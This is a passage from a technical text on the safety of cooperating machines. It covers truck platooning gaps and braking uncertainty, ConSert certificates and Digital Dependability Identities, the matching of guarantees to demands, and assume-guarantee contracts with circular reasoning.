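European inspection rules require a truck to be able to brake at about 5 m/s² in good conditions. Two roadworthy trucks might therefore need a gap of 0.3 seconds or four times that, and the follower can't choose safely without knowing how well both trucks brake. Yet Mascalchi and colleagues report that no available sensor or algorithm could estimate braking performance reliably. They list many reasons, including differences in tyres and brake temperature. On a wet road, a loaded 40-tonne truck on tyres with the best wet-grip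 rating can stop from 80 km/h in a distance up to 25 metres shorter than one on tyres with the worst rating. Platooning may also weaken the follower's brakes, because less air flows over them behind another truck and they run hotter. One remedy the researchers propose is to admit only trucks with good tyres to platoons.

A guarantee from the leader doesn't remove uncertainty about the follower's own braking. In the RSS example, if the leader keeps its promise but the follower brakes at 5 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² its designers assumed, the follower needs another 8.6 metres to stop. That is more than the shortfall when the leader broke its promise. Engineers therefore have little reason to negotiate a guarantee about another truck's braking until they can bound the braking of their own.

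The *HelmUK final report* (2022) from National Highways, which runs England's main roads, describes a British trial in which three DAF trucks platooned on the M5 and M6 motorways 0.8 seconds, or 19 metres, apart. A brake performance estimator adjusted the gap for each truck's weight. After more than 12,000 miles, National Highways concluded that platooning was at least as safe as adaptive cruise control if operators manage the risks at junctions.

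HelmUK does not show that ENSEMBLE was too cautious. ENSEMBLE aimed to let trucks of any brand platoon together, whereas HelmUK's three trucks came from one manufacturer, which could examine both the truck relying on another and the truck it relied on. Each truck also had a trained driver, and they platooned only on approved stretches of one route. The mileage is also small for assessing a rare hazard. At 50 miles an hour it amounts to about 240 hours, and the trucks did not spend all of that time in a platoon. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, if nothing else were known about the system, 240 hours without a failure would give even odds of another 240 without one.

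### What a shorter gap is worth

Saving fuel was the main reason to drive close together, so the value of the leader's guarantee depends partly on how much fuel trucks save by closing the last few metres. In track tests, trucks save more as the gap shrinks, but they also save a lot at gaps that need no guarantee. U.S. Department of Transportation (2018) reports a test of three trucks at gaps from 17 to 43 metres, in which the platoon saved between 5.2 and 7.8 per cent. That is a range of 2.6 percentage points across every gap, speed, weight and type of trailer in the test, so moving from 29 metres to 16 would probably add less than that to the saving.

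The leading truck in a platoon saves energy only when the gap behind it is short. In *Impact of Lateral Alignment on the Energy Savings of a Truck Platoon*, Lammert, McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) report that their own and earlier tests found no measurable saving for the leader beyond about 25 metres. They measured savings above 10 per cent for a following truck at close distances. At gaps of 6 to 23 metres, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory measured savings of up to 5.3 per cent for the leader and 9.7 per cent for the follower. At 4 metres, the leader of a three-truck platoon saved up to 10 per cent, according to Transport Canada's *Influences on energy savings of heavy trucks using cooperative adaptive cruise control*.

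This affects who would want to give a guarantee. The lead truck's owner accepts weaker braking and some responsibility for the truck behind. In return, the owner saves a little fuel at a 16-metre gap and none at 29 metres. National Highways observes that the small saving for the lead vehicle could discourage different operators from platooning together.

Real roads reduce the benefit further. The HelmUK trucks used 0.5 per cent less fuel across the three vehicles when platooning 0.8 seconds apart than when using adaptive cruise control, which kept them about 1.6 seconds apart. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The trucks had to separate at nine out of ten junctions and burned fuel accelerating to close up again. National Highways estimates that they would have saved 4.1 per cent without interruptions. In another road trial, TNO (2023), a Dutch research organisation,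 found that a controller tuned partly for fail-safety made the trailing truck vary its speed so much that it used more energy.

ENSEMBLE's longer gap did not reduce fuel consumption, according to CORDIS's *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*, the EU's summary of the project's results. This is consistent with the track tests because they compared platoons with trucks driving alone, whereas ENSEMBLE compared its platoon with present traffic, in which trucks already follow one another about as closely.

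CORDIS adds that fleet owners have a direct business case only for the version with driverless followers, mainly because it reduces the cost of drivers. That version also relies most on a neighbour. Its followers depend on the leader for far more than its braking limit, because they need its driver to find a way through traffic and, as Mascalchi and colleagues note, cannot drive by themselves.

### Self-sufficient and cooperative designs

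Engineers disagree about how far a vehicle should rely on other systems. In a self-sufficient design, the vehicle stays safe using its own sensors and assumptions, and uses messages from other systems only to improve efficiency. In a cooperative design, its safety can depend on those messages.

The strongest argument for self-sufficiency is that a road vehicle needs it anyway. A car without a radio may cut in between two trucks, and the leader's guarantee does not cover that car. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* assumes a braking limit for such a car and corrects it if the car brakes harder. Platoons also break up often. The HelmUK trucks spent only 53.5 per cent of their driving time in one. A truck must be able to drive safely without its neighbours the rest of the time, so each guarantee it uses in the platoon adds a way to fail. A manufacturer can also test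 a self-sufficient truck without waiting for competitors to agree on a standard or fit the same equipment.

Cooperation can supply facts that no sensor on the vehicle could obtain. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on radio communication between vehicles and their surroundings (V2X), points out that other vehicles and buildings block a car's view. Messages can reveal a hidden pedestrian or a car braking several places ahead.

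A self-sufficient vehicle can handle a blocked view safely, but it has to slow down. Mair and Althoff's platooning protocol, for instance, requires each vehicle always to be able to stop within the range of its sensors. Suppose a van approaches a corner and can see 15 metres of road. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², it can stop in that distance only if it drives at 39 km/h or less. If a roadside camera covers the next 15 metres and reports them clear, the van can drive at up to 58 km/h. Over a whole city, such differences could decide whether a driverless service is fast enough for people to use.

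With the same numbers, relying on the camera is dangerous if it misses a child standing just beyond the corner. The van first sees the child from 15 metres away, reacts, brakes, and is still travelling at 48 km/h when it reaches the child. If it had approached at 39 km/h, it would have stopped in time. Zhang and colleagues accept that the benefits of cooperation depend on how quickly and reliably messages arrive and on whether the receiver can trust them.

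Vehicles that can drive alone can combine the two positions. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* starts from worst-case values for the vehicles ahead. Each platoon member continually transmits its own limits to the vehicles behind, which may then use those limits to close the gap. This is a better default than either position alone because the vehicle gains efficiency from its neighbours but can still drive without them. But the shorter gap is safe only if the transmitted limits are correct, so a truck following at 16 metres still depends on its neighbours, even if it could have followed at 29 metres without relying on them.

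Some machines cannot fall back on operating alone. The driverless vans in the parcel depot follow paths from a central computer and can do little without it except stop. A drone that loses satellite positioning may not even be able to stop, because it has to land somewhere. For such machines, assuming the worst is not a cautious alternative to relying on the neighbour's guarantee, because it may mean giving up the function or landing without a reliable position.

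### A decision rule

Engineers can start with the worst-case value and replace it with a neighbour's guarantee only after they have answered four questions:

1. How much better is the guarantee than the best value they can justify or measure without it?
2. What happens if the guarantee is false?
3. Can the relying system discover this with its own sensors before anyone gets hurt?
4. How long does the relying system need to reach its fallback, and will the guarantee hold for that long?

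If relying on a neighbour's guarantee brings little benefit, developers should keep the worst-case value, since a guarantee also requires testing and negotiation. If a false guarantee would use up only a little distance, they can rely on the guarantee with an added margin. If a false guarantee could cause a serious accident, the relying system must be able to detect the error and reach its fallback in time. If it can't, confidence in the guarantee has to come entirely from the neighbour. The neighbour's developers must have built the function to the integrity level that the hazard requires, and the neighbour must give enough notice before it withdraws the guarantee.

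The follower can readily rely on the leader's reported speed. The follower's radar checks that speed independently before any emergency, and the designers can allow for a 2 km/h error by adding 1.9 metres to the gap.

The leader's braking limit is much harder to accept. Relying on it lets the follower drive 7 to 13 metres closer, which probably saves less than 2.6 per cent of fuel on an open road and almost nothing on a motorway with many junctions. If the limit is false, the follower hits the leader at about 9 metres per second. The follower can't check the limit until the leader brakes, and by then it has 2.7 seconds left and is already braking.

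The fallback is to widen the gap from 16.3 to 29.1 metres. ENSEMBLE's simulations let trucks differ in speed by at most 3 km/h while widening a gap, so the follower needs about 15 seconds. It can do this if the leader gives 15 seconds' notice and keeps to its limit meanwhile, but not if the first sign that the limit was false is the leader braking. Longer platoons need more time. In one ENSEMBLE simulation, each of three trucks waited for the one in front to finish, and the last needed about 40 seconds to widen its gap by 10 metres. The platoon would therefore need warning of a slippery stretch about 900 metres before reaching it.

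For trucks with drivers, then, the worst-case gap is the better choice unless the leader can guarantee its limit at ASIL D and with notice, because the fuel saving is too small to justify relying on a weaker guarantee.

For the drone without satellite positioning, the same questions can lead to the opposite answer. Suppose it knows its own position only to within 40 metres, its neighbours guarantee to locate it to within 2 metres, and the nearest clear landing area is 20 metres wide. Relying on even a moderate-integrity guarantee may then be safer than ignoring it. The drone's engineers should compare the risk that the neighbours are wrong with the risk of landing up to 40 metres from the intended spot, because those are the drone's only options.

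## Writing the guarantees and demands

Engineers who rely on a neighbour have to write down what they are relying on, in a form that two companies read the same way and a computer can check. The follower can use an error bound such as 2 km/h to calculate how much to add to its gap, but the bound alone doesn't specify when it applies or how far to trust it.

### What a claim has to state

A complete claim about the leader's speed could look like this:

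| Part | Illustrative content | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Reported speed is too high | The follower doesn't know which failure the claim covers |
| Bound and unit | By at most 2 km/h | The follower can't calculate a margin |
| Conditions | Both speed sources healthy, 40 to 90 km/h | The follower may use the claim where nobody tested it |
| Integrity level | ASIL D | Nobody knows how rarely the bound may fail |
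| Validity | 2 seconds from the time stamp | An old claim looks like a current one |

Reich and colleagues describe a ConSert as having most of these parts: a failure with its bound, the situations in which the bound holds, and the confidence it deserves. The time limit matters because some facts behind a claim change quickly. Müller (2019) notes in *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems* that evidence gathered during operation stays valid only briefly, and that how long depends on how fast the monitored property can change. For example, a truck's tyre type will stay the same for the whole trip, but a measured message delay may be out of date within a second.

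Schneider and colleagues write such claims in a compact notation. In their example, a baler controls the tractor pulling it, and one claim is `SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d`. `SelfAcc` is the failure, in which the tractor accelerates by itself, and `Standstill` is the situation. `AgPL = d` gives the grade on the integrity scale for farm machines, which runs from a to e. A second claim, about accelerating too late, also has a parameter of 30 seconds.

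Leaving out the unit can be as dangerous as leaving out the number. Suppose the leader's maker guarantees a speed error of at most 2, meaning metres per second, and the follower's software interprets it as kilometres per hour. At 80 km/h, with the leader braking at 6.5 m/s², the follower adds 1.9 metres to its gap when it should add 6.5.

### The hazard sets the integrity level

The relying system's engineers decide what integrity to demand by assessing the harm that would follow if the claim were false. In the baler example, they ask how badly someone could be hurt, whether anyone could prevent it, and how often people are nearby. A tractor that starts moving by itself can kill, and a bystander can't control it. Close to housing, people might be exposed for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time, which requires AgPL d. In remote fields, the figure might be 0.1 to 1 per cent, and AgPL c is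 enough.

The baler's maker can't lower the demand just because the tractor's maker can only guarantee AgPL c, since none of these questions concerns the tractor's electronics and the danger near housing is unchanged. It can instead restrict what the baler does. Schneider and colleagues give the baler three levels of guarantee: full automation anywhere, full automation only in certain areas, and a default that is always available but excludes automated steering and starting from standstill. The machine could tell the areas apart by comparing its satellite position with an annotated map. That check must itself be safe, because a wrong position would allow the weaker guarantee next to a playground.

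For the two trucks, the demand on the leader's speed is rated ASIL D because the hazard behind it, too short a gap, has that rating. A leader that guarantees its speed only at ASIL C does not meet the demand by itself. However, the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent safeguards, for instance one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, as long as the pair still satisfies ASIL D. The follower's makers could therefore accept the ASIL C guarantee if their own radar checks the leader's speed and they can show that no single fault would make both wrong.

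### From a safety case to a certificate

Engineers don't invent guarantees and demands separately from the safety case. They extract them from it. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the opening of an online book on ConSerts that the German research institute published in 2022, describes how. Each cooperating machine has its own safety case, and each case stops wherever the argument reaches a statement of the form "if another system provides a service with the following properties". The other machine's safety case continues from there. The engineers then convert each case:

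1. The goal at the top of the case becomes a guarantee.
2. Each leaf that begins "if another system provides" becomes a demand.
3. A leaf that people or sensors can check only during operation becomes runtime evidence. It may be a sensor reading, a manual inspection or an assumption about the site.
4. Where the argument needs all of its branches, an AND gate joins them. Where one branch is enough, the gate is an OR.
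5. The engineers repeat this for every level of guarantee, so that each has its own tree of conditions.

Leaves settled before deployment, such as brake test results, don't appear in the certificate, but they are the reason an assessor could approve it.

The result is a success tree, which shows what has to be true for a guarantee to hold. A fault tree shows what would make it fail, so engineers swap the AND and OR gates when they convert one into the other. The OR gate above the platoon's five causes becomes an AND gate, since the gap is safe only if none of them occurs. The follower's certificate is much shorter than that list suggests, because its designers have already accounted for several of the causes with worst-case values.

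Mathematically, each guarantee is a Boolean function of the demands and the runtime evidence, so its inputs and output are all either true or false. A ConSert is a set of these functions, one for each level of guarantee the machine can offer.

Fraunhofer IESE provides software that turns the certificate into a program for the machine's computer. The program has about 150 fixed lines plus roughly ten for each element of the certificate, so a person can read all of it. If a property's value is unknown, the program treats the condition as unmet. In 2022 engineers could check this code by hand, but they could not yet verify the compiler that translates it for the processor.

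### Who certifies it, and who defines the terms

An assessor approves a ConSert before the machine goes into use. Schneider and colleagues would have safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies do this, depending on the industry, after a strict manual check of the safety argument. The check has to cover the conditions as well as the guarantees. For the follower, the assessor checks whether the gap is safe whenever the leader's error is within 2 km/h and the other conditions hold. The assessor doesn't have to examine the leader, because the leader's own certificate covers it. Each manufacturer therefore needs to analyse only its direct dependencies.

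Someone also has to be responsible for the combined system. In the baler example, the manufacturers agree that this is the maker of the application in control, which here is the baler. The baler's manufacturer therefore starts with the hazards of the combined system. If a hazard's cause lies in the tractor or a third company's sensor, the baler's manufacturer translates that cause into a demand or a piece of runtime evidence.

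Two certificates can be matched only if they use the same terms. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations or similar bodies to define these terms for each industry, perhaps by extending IEC 61360, an existing international dictionary of product data. Each definition covers the type of service, the type of property, and whether the property's value is true-or-false, a category such as good or bad, or a number with a unit. Software can then compare a guarantee with a demand when the machines connect.

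Evidence needs a shared definition when it depends on information from another machine. For example, the follower can calculate message delay only if the leader stamps each message with the time and their clocks are synchronized. A truck maker can check its own wheel sensor however it likes, because no other company has to understand the method.

### The platoon certificates

Reich and colleagues wrote one certificate for each truck in their platoon. The arrows below point from the conditions to the guarantee they support:

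```
LEADER
wheel-speed source healthy AND
engine-based speed healthy            -> speed at most 2 km/h too high
engine-based speed healthy            -> speed at most 4 km/h too high
(no condition)                        -> no safe speed available

FOLLOWER
leader's error at most 2 km/h AND
message delay below 300 ms AND
own speed measurement healthy         -> high-quality platooning
leader's error at most 4 km/h AND
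message delay below 300 ms AND
own speed measurement healthy         -> medium-quality platooning
(no condition)                        -> no safe platooning
```

"High quality" means a shorter gap. The gap is safe at both levels because the follower always allows for the largest error the leader's guarantee permits. The last entry for each truck has no conditions, so there is always a valid answer.

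The leader can guarantee 2 km/h because it measures its speed in two ways, using the stability control system's wheel sensors and calculating it from the engine speed. If the stability control system fails, only the engine-based value is left and the guarantee weakens to 4 km/h. The leader then no longer meets the follower's demand for high-quality platooning but still meets its demand for medium quality, so the trucks continue with a longer gap between them.

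With the earlier values (a leader that might brake at 9.81 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, of which the radio may use up to 0.3), the safe-distance formula requires a gap of 30.3 metres for a speed error of 2 km/h and 31.5 metres for an error of 4 km/h. Losing the wheel sensors therefore adds 1.2 metres to the required gap, but without the second level the same fault would have ended the platoon.

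Reich and colleagues' diagram of the certificates gives no integrity level or validity time for these guarantees, and a real certificate would need both. If the trucks may differ in speed by at most 3 km/h while the gap widens, as in the ENSEMBLE simulations, the follower needs about 1.5 seconds to gain 1.2 metres. The leader would have to keep its error within 2 km/h for that long after the wheel sensors fail. If it can't, the follower always has to keep the extra 1.2 metres in reserve, and the stricter guarantee has no benefit.

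### A laser scanner and a robot arm

The same method works for machines very different from trucks. In the worked example from Fraunhofer IESE, a robot arm picks parts out of boxes on a workbench while a person brings and removes the boxes. The main danger is the arm hitting the person. A laser scanner watches the floor around the bench, and the arm has to slow down or stop as someone approaches. According to the risk analysis, this safeguard must meet performance level d on a machinery scale that runs from a to e.

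Time is the property that connects the two devices. The scanner guarantees that nobody can reach the arm within a certain number of seconds, and the arm demands at least as many seconds as it needs to stop. The scanner's maker doesn't have to know anything about the arm, and a fence could satisfy the same demand.

The book calculates the scanner's guarantee by assuming that a person walks at 1,600 millimetres per second:

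```
t0   = (ts + ti)·n + tp
C    = 1200 − 0.4·H
Smin = 1600·t0 + TZ + ZR + C
t    = (S − Smin) / 1600
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| ts | Time for one scan | 40 ms |
| ti | Extra time to avoid interference | 0 ms |
| n | Scans evaluated before the scanner reacts | 2 |
| tp | Signal processing time | 35 ms |
| TZ | Measurement tolerance | 100 mm |
| ZR | Allowance for reflections | 200 mm |
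| H | Height at which the scanner is installed | 300 mm |
| C | Allowance for reaching in undetected | 1,080 mm |
| S | Depth of the zone that is empty | 3,000 or 4,000 mm |

The scanner needs t0 = 0.115 seconds to react, during which a person walks 184 millimetres. Adding the three allowances gives Smin = 1,564 millimetres. If the monitored zone is only that deep, the scanner uses all the available time and can guarantee 0 seconds to any other system. With an empty zone of 3 metres, a person takes 0.89 seconds to cross the remaining 1,436 millimetres. This figure is rounded down because rounding up would make the guarantee false.

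Between the scanner and the arm, the book places a third certificate for the workspace. It subtracts the time that messages need to cross the network, here 0.1 seconds. Suppose the arm needs 1.2 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.6 seconds from reduced speed:

| Empty zone | Scanner's guarantee | Workspace's guarantee | Fastest speed the arm can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 m | 0 s | None | Stopped |
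| 3 m | 0.89 s | 0.79 s | Reduced |
| 4 m | 1.52 s | 1.42 s | Full |

An arm with a heavier load takes longer to stop. If the arm can't measure its load, its makers have to assume the heaviest one. If it can, they can add further variants to the certificate that let a lightly loaded arm move faster.

Settings that look unrelated to safety can change the result. Someone might raise n from 2 to 16 so that dust sets the scanner off less often. The 14 extra scans take 0.56 seconds, which leaves the workspace with a guarantee of 0.23 seconds for the 3-metre zone. The arm would then have to stop where it could previously work at reduced speed.

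Two of the conditions depend on a health and safety engineer, who has to approve the installation and confirm that the arm's speed modes are configured correctly. The approval and the confirmation are both runtime evidence, even though no sensor can supply them, because they concern a factory that the manufacturers have never seen.

The generated code in the book also contains a conflict of the kind an assessor has to look for. One guarantee, that no person is in the far zone, holds if the installation is approved and either the zone is empty or the detected object approaches at no more than 2 metres per second. The formula, however, assumes 1.6 metres per second. Someone walking at 2 metres per second would cover the same distance in four fifths of the calculated time. Each line of the code is valid by itself, so software that only compares terms and units would not detect the conflict.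 The conflict isn't a fault in a working product, as Fraunhofer IESE warns that its risk assessment is an illustration and may be incomplete or wrong.

### What a Digital Dependability Identity adds

A ConSert contains the conditions for a guarantee but not the reasons for believing it. The reasons are in the safety case, the hazard analysis and the fault trees, often in separate tools at separate companies. Reich and colleagues see the lack of a formal link between safety arguments and the analyses that support them as a basic problem. If a supplier revises a fault tree, someone has to work out by hand which claims the change affects.

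A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) puts these documents into one linked model. The maker issues it when the product is released and updates it throughout the product's life. Software can then trace a change in a component to the claims that rely on it. This matters because, according to Schneider and colleagues, a company may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain controller in a year. The supplier can hide details that would reveal its design. Schneider and colleagues also propose a central registry of DDIs, so that a company developing a new machine can check whether it would fit with machines already in use.

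The exchange needs a common file format. *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023) presents the DEIS project's format, which isn't tied to any particular engineering tool. Companies can use it even if their products never negotiate with one another. In a railway case described in *DEIS*, the makers of trackside and on-board train control equipment exchange DDIs during development to reduce the work of certifying the two parts together.

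Reich and colleagues use a much smaller version in the truck, containing only the guarantees and demands, the logic connecting them and a list of what the truck has to monitor. A ConSert can supply all of this. The later SESAME project, on groups of robots, developed the executable DDI, or EDDI. According to CORDIS, an EDDI also contains models of safety and security hazards with their causes, effects and possible corrective actions, so it can include a response to a fault as well as an assessment of it. In 2022, Fraunhofer IESE was still working on fitting ConSerts fully into the DDI format.

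*DEIS* also sets out how much of the safety work the machine could eventually do itself. ConSerts are the first and most modest step, because people still write the whole safety case and the machine only fills in facts they knew would be missing. In later steps, the machine would run tests to obtain evidence, then alter the tests, and finally revise the hazard analysis. The project's members consider that last step hardly conceivable today.

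### Contracts that calculate

Under its certificate, the follower can keep platooning with a message delay of 299 milliseconds but must stop at 310, even though the longer delay would require only about 0.3 metres more gap. Engineers can add a third level for slower messages, but every new level means more conditions to write and assess.

Müller's dynamic safety contracts reduce this problem by passing on numbers as well as yes-or-no answers. Besides AND and OR gates, they contain gates that compare two values and gates that calculate a new one. In his platooning example, one module uses three pieces of evidence to work out the smallest safe distance between two vehicles: the leader has detected no danger, the follower has no trouble with traction, and the two vehicles agree on their relative position. If all three hold, the distance is a fixed minimum. If only the first is missing, the module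 uses the current speed to calculate a longer distance, which gives the follower time to detect that the leader is braking. If either of the other two is missing, the module returns a distance too long for platooning.

If the leader sends a speed limit of 80 and then stops transmitting, the 80 stays in the follower's memory and looks current. Müller therefore pairs each number from another vehicle with a separate yes-or-no signal indicating whether it is still valid.

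The fixed minimum distance is a weak point in the example. Müller treats it as safe at any speed because the follower receives the leader's warning almost at once. That is true only if the follower can brake at least as hard as the leader. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², then even if the follower reacts instantly, it needs 10.3 metres more than the leader to stop from 80 km/h and 2.6 metres more from 40 km/h. The module has no input for either vehicle's braking ability.

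Later versions of ConSerts adapt during operation. Fraunhofer IESE's software re-evaluates the conditions throughout, and the platoon certificates change level while the trucks are moving. These versions therefore differ less from Müller's contracts than he suggests when he says that ConSerts mainly suit the moment when machines connect, whereas his contracts adapt continuously afterwards. The remaining difference is the arithmetic, for which Müller gives up some openness. He fixes the connections between his modules in advance to make the result fast and predictable, so a vehicle can't bring in a new kind of evidence once the platoon is running.

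### Uncertain evidence

Both methods depend on conditions that are either met or not. *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues) criticises this because a vehicle is often unsure whether they are met. It proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each link has a probability. The follower enters the probability that its speed is within the limit, that the leader has detected it, and so on. The network then calculates the probability that the platoon is in each of six states, each with a prescribed action.

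In the worked example by Kabir and colleagues, the network gives a 53 per cent probability that the gap and the speed are both acceptable, a 7 per cent probability that the gap is too short, and a 26 per cent probability that the vehicle can't verify its situation. The vehicle continues driving because their rule selects the most likely state and uses the more dangerous one only to break ties. That rule is far too lenient for a hazard graded ASIL D. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the network could support a stricter rule, such as continuing only while the probability of a short gap stays below a limit derived from the hazard. The follower would then need probabilities accurate enough to distinguish a very rare failure from an uncommon one, and that accuracy is difficult to show.

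Components that learn from data make the problem harder. A camera can pass every hardware check while the neural network behind it misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, so "camera healthy" is poor evidence that the network's output is right. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes software called an uncertainty wrapper, which estimates how likely the network's current output is to be wrong, given conditions such as fog. If the estimate is high, the machine can downgrade its guarantee, and a platoon that relies on that guarantee can increase the gap between its vehicles. The estimates are often so high that the machine would react too frequently. Combining estimates over several moments helps. Another approach is to measure how much the current images differ from the training images.

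These estimates are not yet strong evidence that a learned component works as intended. The paper's advice for now is to make other, redundant parts of the system responsible for safety. The leader, for example, could use the camera to improve performance and a simpler sensor to support the bound in its guarantee.

The same paper suggests replacing the yes-or-no logic of ConSerts with one that can handle probabilities and vague categories. This would give up the simplicity that lets engineers build ConSerts to a high integrity level with ordinary methods. Schneider and colleagues regard it as an open question whether AI-based models can ever be assured as effectively as conventional software. Until that question is answered, engineers can use a cautious threshold to convert an uncertain value into a yes-or-no condition. The system loses some performance, but an assessor can still follow the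 logic.

### The price of a shared vocabulary

A certificate can describe only the variants its writers foresaw, and only in terms that other companies accept. Farm machinery makers already have guidelines that define how an implement, such as a baler, sends commands to a tractor. The guidelines don't cover how rarely the tractor will accelerate by mistake, and competitors must also agree on a way to express that to the baler's maker. Schneider and colleagues count the lack of common formats and protocols among the main obstacles to cooperation between machines.

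The right level of detail is also hard to choose. Müller advises against exchanging raw measurements, which another company's machine may not be able to interpret. But if the terms are too general, the receiver can't work out what has gone wrong. For example, "Platooning not possible" covers both a slippery road and a failed radio, and the follower should respond to them differently.

The amount of work depends on how much information the machines have to exchange, so companies can begin with a small vocabulary. The two truck certificates need an agreed definition of one service, reporting speed, with one kind of failure and an error in km/h. The companies also have to agree on integrity levels, validity times and the time stamps on messages. A braking limit would need more work, because the companies would have to settle whether it still applies on a slope, with a full load or when the driver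 presses the pedal to the floor.

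## Checking that the claims fit together

When two machines meet, software compares the guarantees in one certificate with the requirements in the other. Fraunhofer IESE divides this into two stages. At composition time, the software checks whether the certificates could ever work together, so a leader whose certificate doesn't include speed reports fails. At evaluation time, which lasts as long as the machines cooperate, it checks whether the certificates' conditions currently hold. A leader with a broken wheel sensor can pass the first stage and lose its guarantee in the second.

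### Matching a guarantee to a demand

The check at composition time has three parts:

1. The guarantee and the demand name the same type of service, such as speed reporting.
2. Every property in the demand has a counterpart of the same kind in the guarantee.
3. For numbers, the guaranteed range satisfies the demanded range once both are in the same unit.

Suppose the leader guarantees a speed error between 0 and 0.5 metres per second, and the follower requires an error between 0 and 2 km/h. Half a metre per second is 1.8 km/h, so the follower can tolerate any error within the leader's guarantee, and the claims match. If the leader could only guarantee an error of up to 0.6 metres per second, which is 2.16 km/h, the claims would not match.

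For the speed error, the guaranteed range has to lie inside the demanded one. For the robot arm and its laser scanner, the demanded range has to lie inside the guaranteed one, because a guarantee of more time than the arm needs to stop is welcome.

| Quantity | Guaranteed | Demanded | Which range must lie inside the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error | 0 to 1.8 km/h | 0 to 2 km/h | Guaranteed inside demanded | Match |
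| Speed error | 0 to 4 km/h | 0 to 2 km/h | Guaranteed inside demanded | Mismatch |
| Time before a person can reach the arm | 0 to 0.79 s | 0 to 0.6 s (reduced speed) | Demanded inside guaranteed | Match |
| Time before a person can reach the arm | 0 to 0.79 s | 0 to 1.2 s (full speed) | Demanded inside guaranteed | Mismatch |

Software can't work out the direction from the numbers, so whoever defines the quantity has to state it. Fraunhofer IESE labels the two directions "demand at most" and "demand at least", which are easy to confuse. In its own preliminary example, a demand for a transmission delay of at most 5 milliseconds is set to "demand at least". Under the book's matching rule, software would accept a radio link that guarantees a delay of at most 10 milliseconds and reject one that guarantees at most 3. The rest of the check wouldn't catch the mistake, because the service, unit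 and range are all valid. An assessor can find it by testing each quantity with one value that is clearly good enough and one that clearly isn't.

### Contracts and how to join them

Matching deals with one guarantee and one demand at a time. Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to calculate what a whole group can guarantee. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of how the relevant quantities change during a run. The set A contains the behaviours in which the component's surroundings meet the contract's assumptions, and G contains those in which the component meets its guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if all its possible behaviours that are in A are also in G.

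*Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose contract assumes that messages about the vehicle ahead never take more than 100 milliseconds. If that assumption holds, the cruise control guarantees, among other things, that the time to a collision never falls below 3 seconds. If a message takes 150 milliseconds, the cruise control can do anything and still satisfy its contract.

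Before joining two contracts, engineers put each into what they call saturated form, by adding to G every behaviour outside A. The joined contract is then:

```
G = G1 ∩ G2
A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ not (G1 ∩ G2)
```

The first line means that both guarantees hold. The second defines what the pair still needs from the outside world. It starts with both sets of assumptions and then adds every behaviour in which one of the components breaks its own contract, because the outside world isn't responsible for those. As a result, one component's assumption can be dropped if the other's guarantee already covers it.

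For the two platoon trucks, the joined contract guarantees a safe gap if the leader's two speed sources and the follower's own are healthy and the message delay is below 300 milliseconds. The leader guarantees its speed error, so that error is no longer an assumption about the outside world.

Under a related rule, an updated contract can replace the old one if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. If new software lets the leader guarantee 1 km/h under the same conditions, nobody has to recheck the speed claim. If the software also requires a satellite signal, that is a new assumption, and someone has to recheck the claim.

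### When each system relies on the other

The leader's speed guarantee doesn't depend on the follower. Suppose instead that A is safe if B is safe, and B is safe if A is safe. These two claims establish only that A and B are either both safe or both unsafe. The claims would still be true if both systems were unsafe, because each covers only the case where the other system is safe.

When contracts treat a run as a whole, engineers can't fix circular dependencies by wording the claims more carefully. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) proves that such contracts ensure the overall requirement only if each system's requirement keeps it within what its neighbours assume about it and the graph of dependencies contains no loop. Earlier work had already shown that these two conditions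 are enough.

The solution is to consider when a promise breaks. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the value of d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both values start at 0. Each program keeps its value at 0 as long as the other does, so both values stay at 0 for ever. Each program would also eventually set its value to 1 if the other did, but when they run together, neither value ever becomes 1.

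A program can break the first promise only at a particular moment, and the first program to do so would break it while the other was still keeping its own. There is no moment at which a program breaks the second promise, because one that hasn't yet reached 1 might still do so later. Computer scientists call the first type of promise a safety property, whether or not anyone could get hurt.

Circular reasoning about safety properties becomes sound if each promise depends on the other only up to the previous step and both hold at the start:

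```
At step 0, A and B both keep their promises.
If B kept its promise at steps 0 to t−1, A keeps its promise at step t.
If A kept its promise at steps 0 to t−1, B keeps its promise at step t.
```

To see why, suppose a promise breaks, and consider the first step at which this happens. It can't be step 0, where both promises hold. Both systems kept their promises at every earlier step, so their contracts still required them to do so at this one. Whichever system broke its promise therefore violated its contract. So if both systems satisfy their contracts, no promise ever breaks.

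The idea dates back at least to *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981), which applied it to programs that communicate by messages. In this method, a program's promise must hold before any message has passed, and again after each new message if the program's assumption held up to the previous message.

### Two robots in one aisle

Suppose two warehouse robots travel in opposite directions along an aisle with a line down the middle, and each sends the other its position every 0.1 seconds. Each robot keeps to its own side unless the other crosses the line, in which case it dodges and may cross the line too. So neither robot can be guaranteed to stay on its side regardless of what the other does.

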